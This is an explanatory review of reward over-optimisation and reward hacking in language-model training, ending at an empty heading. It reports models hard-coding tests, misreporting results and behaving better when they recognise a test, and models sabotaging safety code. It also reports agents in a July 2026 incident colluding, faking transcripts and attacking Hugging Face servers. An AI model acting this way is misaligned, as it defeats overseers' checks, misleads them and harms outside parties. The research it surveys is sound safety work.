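Random error in the scores is a milder problem than over-optimisation. It can slow progress but never reverses it. Overfitting means that a model does well on its training prompts but not on new ones, and developers can detect it by computing the proxy reward on new prompts. That test doesn't reveal over-optimisation, because an over-optimised model gets high proxy scores on new prompts too. Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, and it can occur without over-optimisation, which is a relation between the average proxy reward and the average intended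 reward. For example, a model may exploit a faulty test in 2% of its answers and improve so much in the other 98% that the average intended reward still rises. However, Wang and colleagues treat the two terms as near-synonyms in their survey.

### Why selection finds errors

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward function overrates it. The highest-scoring answers are often both good and overrated. For example, if nine answers pair each intended reward of 1, 2 or 3 with each error of −1, 0 or +1, the highest score is 4, and it goes to the answer with an intended reward of 3 and an error of +1.

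| Proxy score | Intended reward and error | Average intended reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 + 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 + 0, 2 + 1 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 3 − 1, 2 + 0, 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 − 1, 1 + 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 − 1 | 1 | −1 |

The errors average zero over all nine answers, but the top answer is overrated by 1. It is still the right choice because it also has the highest intended reward. Selection does harm only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those scored just below them.

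Best-of-n selection, which returns the answer with the highest proxy reward out of n, shows how this can happen. Suppose 89% of a model's answers are ordinary and score 0.5 under both rewards, and 10% are good and score 1 under both. The remaining 1% are worthless, scoring 0 under the intended reward but 2 under the proxy. The proxy overrates the model's answers by only 0.02 on average. But selection returns a worthless answer whenever the n answers include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The average intended reward of the selected answer is therefore 0.99ⁿ − 0.5 × 0.89ⁿ.

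| n | Average proxy reward | Average intended reward | Upper limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 0.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 1.47 | 0.53 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 1.92 | 0.08 | 4.55 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as n increases. Selection mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones until about n = 16, then mostly replaces good answers with worthless ones. At n = 256, it returns a worthless answer 92% of the time.

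The last column measures how far selection moves the distribution of answers away from the original model's. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. The best of n answers falls at position u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of answers at that position by this factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor, which works out at

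log n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

The formula is exact if ties never occur, and otherwise gives an upper limit. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of 0 whatever n is.

### Measuring the peak

Plotting the intended reward against the amount of optimisation takes so many judgements that collecting them from people is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model. This model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by PPO, and tracked the gold score.

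The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives these values.

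| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who stopped at n = 16 would get 90% of the possible gain with about a ninth of the samples needed to reach the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

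Larger proxy reward models did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size while β fell as size increased, so the peak came later and was higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

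Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Independent noise, as in the table of nine answers, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which reduces α. The decline in the gold score comes mostly from β, which they attribute to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers even when they are already far too long. Collecting fresh comparisons as the language model changes should therefore help. If developers split a run into k equal parts and fit a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, provided the coefficients stay the same in every round.

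The gold reward model is only a stand-in for people, so the experiment can't measure the further gap between what raters choose and what designers want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might no longer hold once models became capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which do not train a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

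Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and log n is roughly the KL divergence K, which explains why the gold score initially rises with √K. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

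σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Beyond a certain divergence, more optimisation can't help without more comparisons. This useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so doubling the data raises it by about 0.69. For best-of-n, that means n can grow roughly in proportion to M. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the theory gives the rate at which to raise the limit on optimisation as data accumulate, but not where to set it initially.

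To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold score that each proxy could reach by best-of-n selection. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies. Either way, returns diminish quickly, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong, though less exactly. All these results come from choosing or reweighting stored answers, so they still need to be confirmed in models whose parameters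 change during training.

### Does a KL penalty prevent the decline?

A KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, whose answers the reward model presumably scores fairly accurately. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had an effect like stopping training early. At any given divergence from the reference model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they suspected that this result was sensitive to training settings.

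As an earlier example showed, a weak penalty can let a rare, overrated answer dominate the policy's output, and even the best penalty may help little. In the best-of-n example, where 1% of answers are worthless but score 2, the best penalty (β near 1) raises the average intended reward only from 0.545 to 0.555. Best-of-16 reached 0.77 because it uses only the ranking of the answers, whereas the KL-penalised policy also favours an answer more the further its score exceeds the others.

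*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Suppose a model behaves like the reference model, except that a fraction 10 ÷ t of its answers have an error of at least t. Its average proxy reward rises by roughly 10 or more. Its divergence from the reference model depends on how often the reference model gives such answers.

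| Error t | How often the trained model gives such answers | KL divergence if the reference model's frequency is 1 ÷ t² | KL divergence if it is e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, shown in the third column, the model can gain 10 points of proxy reward with almost no penalty by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so the intended reward hardly improves. With the light tail in the last column, the same gain requires about 10 units of divergence however the model achieves it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the intended reward, and the intended reward is itself light-tailed with no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough can raise the average intended reward to any level.

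Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring random text and answers from a Llama model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text with the highest possible score under the larger reward model. Giving the best text they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, and the divergence would be 13.35 because the Llama model was so unlikely to write that text.

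That is reassuring about one extreme failure in two fairly old reward models. But the assumption that errors are independent of quality is probably false, as Kwa and colleagues accept, since features such as length affect both. Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting the range of the reward. The model can still over-optimise, because a bad answer can earn the maximum score, as when a program that cheats to pass its tests gets the same 1 as a correct program.

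### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic scoring deals with the errors more directly, by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that the reward model may not be able to judge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The small network does this badly on unusual answers, so its error α(x, y) serves as a warning. They then choose the answer with the highest value of

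R(x, y) − λα(x, y),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested this on best-of-n selection with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The small network had seen only answers to problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics collection. MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard has reasoning tasks of other kinds. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

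| Basis for choosing the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty cut the decline from 7.7 points to 1.5 and raised the peak, but on BigBench-Hard it still left a drop of 7.5 points. Most surprisingly, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model (last row) worked best on both unfamiliar datasets. The reward model apparently made the choice of answers worse there, and subtracting a penalty from its scores can only partly correct for that.

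Yu and colleagues tested pessimism, which lowers the scores of unusual answers, by selecting among answers from a fixed model. Reward training is a harder test because the model could learn to write bad answers that look typical. Pessimism also penalises unusual good answers, which matters more as models begin to solve problems in ways their developers did not expect.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

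In programming and agent tasks, the proxy is usually a set of tests or a check on the final state of a computer. A model can pass these without doing the work, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, finding a stored answer, or changing the tests. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of exploitation: exaggerating surface features such as length, inventing reasoning to go with an answer, targeting the weaknesses of a particular judge, and tampering with the tests, logs and tools that produce the score.

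Group-based training can strongly reinforce cheating when a task is too hard. If two of eight attempts pass honestly and one passes by cheating, GRPO gives all three the same advantage of +1.29. If only one attempt passes, and it cheated, it gets +2.65, and cheating is the only way of passing that the model learns from that group. Impossible tasks left in the training data by mistake are therefore especially harmful, because every reward they produce is undeserved.

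The behaviour is still common in independent tests designed to provoke it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports results from a benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, with nearly all the cheating in two environments, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%. In one environment, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

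These figures came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They are probably much higher than the rates in everyday use, because the tasks invite cheating. But a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look more honest than it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of the same model for vetted users. The card reports that awareness of being tested influenced a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%.

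Graders can also miss the cheating. Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code, but its descriptions of its solutions sounded so innocent that the runs the grader had flagged looked like false alarms when peralice first skimmed them. On an ordinary programming benchmark with a flawed scoring rule, the model did much of its work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 but is much better at avoiding obvious traps. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also describes cheating as quite common when AI agents work for a long time on very difficult tasks.

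### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, describes what the agents were trying to achieve in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

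Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended weakness. So most of their activity before the attack was aimed at making a false success look genuine, by replacing the target program, altering the records of what they had done or interfering with the grading. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% managed to fake some entries, all on a small scale. The same effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs and learn how the scorer worked. METR judges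 that this was a stronger motive than stealing solutions.

The fitted curves describe pressure towards whatever the proxy rewards. But these agents worked hard to satisfy a check that didn't exist, so their behaviour depended on what they believed about the scorer. Some also accepted a high risk of failing their own task to get information for the others, so they weren't simply maximising their own scores. METR interprets their reasoning as showing that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

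METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour. Its three investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so the percentages are rough. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and most of them had impossible tasks.

### Is reward hacking well defined?

Calling something reward hacking assumes that the designers' intention is clear. Chess experiments are the standard case in debates about this. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without encouragement, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work. Critics objected that a model given access to the game's files and told to win might reasonably think it was allowed to edit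 them. The models behaved differently on the same task, which suggests that ambiguity is not the whole explanation, though models may also differ in how they interpret an instruction.

Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested the objection by repeating a more recent chess experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt said that the test was of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored a point. Astra had access to a chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned it in its final reports. Minh Hoang then changed the description of what was being tested, without forbidding the engine.

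| What the prompt said it was testing | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", defined in a linked file as the use of one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning", with no linked file | 1 of 10 |
| Three linked definitions of two to five words, all mentioning reasoning | 0 of 30 |
| A linked definition that read "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

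Minh Hoang concludes that the original result is weak evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule, because Astra may not have understood that the rule existed. The samples are small, and even if Astra used the engine 45% of the time under the long definition, it would still go five games without it about once in 20 tries. But the results with the shorter definitions support the same conclusion, and Minh Hoang tested those definitions in new games after choosing them. Astra also lost all five games with the long definition and scored nothing, so a clear instruction outweighed the chance of a point. Its silence about the engine is harder to interpret, because a player might not mention an engine either because it thought engines were allowed or because it had something to hide.

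The experiment separates two questions that people tend to conflate under the term "reward hacking". The first is whether the score still measured what the designers wanted. It did not, since 19 wins by an engine are no evidence of how well Astra plays chess, even if Astra had acted in good faith. In reward training, those games would have earned full marks and made engine use more likely. The second question is whether the model knowingly did something it was not supposed to do, which depends on the wording and on what the model understood. Ambiguity is a good defence against this second charge in the chess games, but a poor one in the Hugging Face case, where METR found that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical before they joined it.

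Better wording is also easier to find after seeing how a model responds. In a comment on Minh Hoang's post, Brendan Long points out that an experimenter can try many phrasings and see which one works, but someone who relies on an AI system needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. Minh Hoang tried 41 shorter versions and chose five to test further. With one of those five, the model still used an engine in three games out of ten.

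## What a high reward does not settle about the model

The expected reward J depends only on how likely the model is to give each answer to each training prompt. Two models that match on every prompt in D have the same J, even if they behave differently on all other prompts or reach the same answers for different reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. Its scores couldn't show this, because running right always reached the coin.

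Suppose two language models always admit their mistakes on the training prompts and get a reward of 1. Model A admits mistakes to anyone, but model B admits them only when it predicts that somebody will check. If B predicts a check on every training prompt but on only 70% of similar requests after release, it will hide its mistakes in the other 30%. More training on the same prompts won't correct this, because every answer already scores 1 and so every advantage is zero. Whether training produces A or B depends on the starting model and on what the network learns most easily, neither of which appears in J.

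### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Model B is a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward function in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches a released model. People often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), one of Højmark's co-authors, gives an example of each combination of the two in a note, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

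| | Acts on beliefs about what scores well | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Unintended behaviour that scores well** | A model concludes that hard-coding the expected test outputs will earn more reward, and does so | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles because this earns points |
| **Intended behaviour** | A model sees that it could hard-code the outputs, but refrains because a grader would probably notice | A model solves a programming task without considering how anyone will score it |

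The boat's controller was a small network with no concept of a grader, so it can't have been seeking reward in this sense. It is harder to tell whether the model that refrains from hard-coding is seeking reward, because it behaves exactly as the developers wanted. They would find out why it behaved well only if it came to believe that nobody was checking or that the check was easy to fool.

A model might seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both, since the two kinds of model behave alike as long as a grader is present. They also treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation. A model may reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training but never in ordinary conversation.

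### The argument that training produces reward-seekers

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers do more reward training. Their argument, which draws on earlier work by Joe Carlsmith and others, has roughly these steps:

1. Reward training strengthens whatever processes in the network lead to high-scoring answers.
2. Working out what the grader favours, and then supplying it, leads to high scores under almost any reward function.
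3. Capable models know enough about how developers train them to reason in this way.
4. This reasoning helps in many environments, so training strengthens it in all of them, whereas a trick that works in one environment gains strength only there.
5. With enough varied training, a model will therefore tend to acquire a general habit of aiming at reward.

Aiming to do what the developers want is as general a goal as seeking reward, and it scores just as well wherever the grader agrees with the developers, so reward-seeking has an advantage only where they differ. Suppose a grader is right on 98% of tasks, and on the rest gives 1 to a bad answer and 0 to the intended one. A model that always predicts the grader correctly averages 0.02 more than one that always does what the developers intended. That advantage could add up over a long run, though a model that thinks about graders also uses tokens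 to do so and sometimes guesses wrong. Better graders shrink the advantage, but even a perfect grader gives a successful reward-seeker full marks, so training can't remove the habit once the model has it.

In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is initially very rare, provided that the training environments are diverse enough. The boundary between where it wins and where it doesn't is close to a straight line when both rarity and diversity are on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking therefore multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. This makes the fourth step more precise, but a toy model can't show where real training runs lie relative to the boundary.

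### Turner's objection

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that many writers had assumed rather than shown that a trained agent wants reward, because they took this to follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. Turner suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", which describes what the number does in training and does not imply that the agent likes it.

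In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, the active processes in its network concern rubbish, bins and how to grip things, so the update strengthens those processes. If the robot later learned about the button and could press it, doing so would strengthen its tendency to press buttons. But its training has not made it care about strengthening that tendency, so it has no motive to press the button. An agent would come to aim at reward only if it had already been thinking about reward when it did something that scored well.

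This is a good objection to the claim that reward-seeking follows by definition, but a weaker one to the argument above. As the third step of that argument points out, language models, unlike Turner's robot, were trained on a lot of text about how developers train and test them. If a model reasons about its grader and the resulting answer scores well, then on Turner's account the update strengthens that reasoning. The remaining disagreement is about how often this happens and how much the reasoning raises the score.

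Turner argues in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that a model that hard-codes test outputs has found an unintended solution to its task, which is different from pursuing the reward signal itself. One reader replied that OpenAI's o3 probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could, and seemed to want to "solve the task" only in certain programming contexts. But the reader also thought that reward training might turn capable models at least partly into "fitness-seekers", with dangers similar to those of pure reward optimisers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses this term for a family of motivations that do well under selection by training. Reward-seeking is one of them, and it is far from certain that any will arise.

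### Looking for reward-seeking in trained models

The reasoning that models write down is one source of evidence. Højmark and colleagues tested early and late versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but attached data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model ignored the user's request.

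A model can also represent its grader internally without mentioning it in its output. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the network represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat. When the researchers suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which is direct evidence that the model used this representation to score well.

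Neither method shows how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. One test is to add a claim about the grader to the prompt and see how the behaviour changes, but a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model facing a conflict between users and a grader decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that.

Højmark and colleagues therefore used further training to change what the model believed. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that presented the claim as true. The researchers then trained the model to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how an AI model responded, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

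In early trials, it was not enough to change one belief at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain programming style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader likes may infer that users like it too. The researchers dealt with this by setting two parties against each other. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers style f and the developers prefer the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two copies use style f, the measure is

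gap = log(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)).

A positive gap means the grader's preference has more influence than the developers'. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 50%, their odds of using it are 4 and 1, so the gap is log 4 − log 1 ≈ 1.39. Log odds make it easier to compare styles a model rarely uses with styles it nearly always uses.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please users, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please a grader. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the party each version was trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers note that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. Both explanations are reasonable, but the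 researchers offered them after seeing the result, so changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

### What happened to o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the o3 run. It covered three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in favour of the grader over every other party grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less consistent on longer tasks where the model worked as an agent.

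The researchers then looked at honesty instead of style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and must then either break the promise or fail the task. The table shows how often the early and late checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
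|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time. Documents about a grader that rewards finished tasks hardly changed that rate, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty cut it to 9%, although OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only the 9% rate would think the model was fairly honest. Switching from the honesty documents to the finished-task documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70 at the late checkpoint, but only roughly doubled them at the early one. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify a report to regulators.

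Models that had learned to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 had both learned to edit the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. On short Python tasks, the average difference in style between the two sets of documents rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least GPT-OSS-120B had apparently learned something more general than how to edit tests.

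Højmark and colleagues list several limitations. The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run, and the tasks were mostly short and simple. OpenAI's published rules for its models, or something else they didn't test, might influence behaviour more than the grader does. The extra training could have changed more than the intended beliefs, and models did not always recall the documents in complicated tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

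vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after training with program-checked rewards. The effect did not appear. This counts against the idea that any such training makes a model noticeably more reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result. Programming made up less than a quarter of the prompts for Olmo 3's reasoning model, and OpenAI's run was presumably much larger. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean either that it isn't a reward-seeker or that the set-up was poor. vigji has published the code, documents and results, so others can look into this.

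Meinke goes further than these experiments and writes that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Meinke cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which training had surely never rewarded. The agents reasoned their way to it in pursuit of a high score. The reasoning in the transcripts supports this reading of those agents, but the contrastive experiments cover only a few models, and their results range from a very large effect to none.

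### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

Reward hacking in one kind of task can also make a model behave badly in others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those methods. One method was to end the program with a success code before the tests could run.

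As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect. Training had not rewarded any of these behaviours except the cheating. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing only conversations would have missed the problem.

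The most surprising remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The likely explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating when it understands that it shouldn't strengthens a general willingness to do what it shouldn't, whereas a model whose prompt allows cheating is only following instructions. Redwood Research makes the related point about selection that a model with good intentions can score nearly as well as a reward-seeker if its instructions permit whatever the grader rewards.

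The researchers deliberately chose environments that were easy to cheat in and told the model how to cheat, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread to other behaviour, but not how often this happens in normal training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some of the same effects in Olmo-7B, so they are not unique to Anthropic's models. In Olmo-7B, misalignment was more common in runs where the model reasoned about the hack.

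Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating itself, so developers still have to repair the reward if they want a model that solves the tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dubiński and others that found common remedies of this kind can leave misbehaviour that appears only when something in the context triggers it. A test without the trigger would miss this misbehaviour.

### The goblins

A reward can also spread a habit that has nothing to do with cheating. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then noticed that responses to users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy made up 2.5% of all responses but contained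 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy and playful. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task, it found that this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses. But OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, and during training, mentions of the creatures also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion.

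The same parameters produce the model's Nerdy answers and all its other answers, so a change in one setting can carry over to others. OpenAI describes a second route through supervised fine-tuning, where developers often reuse a model's answers as examples. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not publish a run with only the reward removed, so we don't know how much each route contributed.

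OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress them. The habit was harmless, and easy to search for once somebody thought to look. A slight tendency to overstate how well a task had gone could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to find because no single word would identify it.

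### Which safety training carries over

Developers would like good behaviour to spread beyond the situations covered in training. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits improved behaviour in areas that the added conversations didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of getting good behaviour to spread. They tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave.

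The most direct method, training on cases that resembled the test, improved the test score, but the model did no better in separate audits of its behaviour. Training the model to give people good advice on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, even though the model was not the one facing temptation in those dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

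We would expect the direct method to fail if a model can learn what a certain kind of test rewards without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The other methods give the model reasons that apply to more than one situation. But the results don't establish that the model now acts for those reasons, because it could also learn from such material what developers hope to see. Højmark and colleagues describe preliminary evidence that this matters. In earlier experiments, training models not to scheme carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They suspect that safety training may become less effective as models get better at recognising when someone is scoring them.

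### Measuring what makes a trait spread

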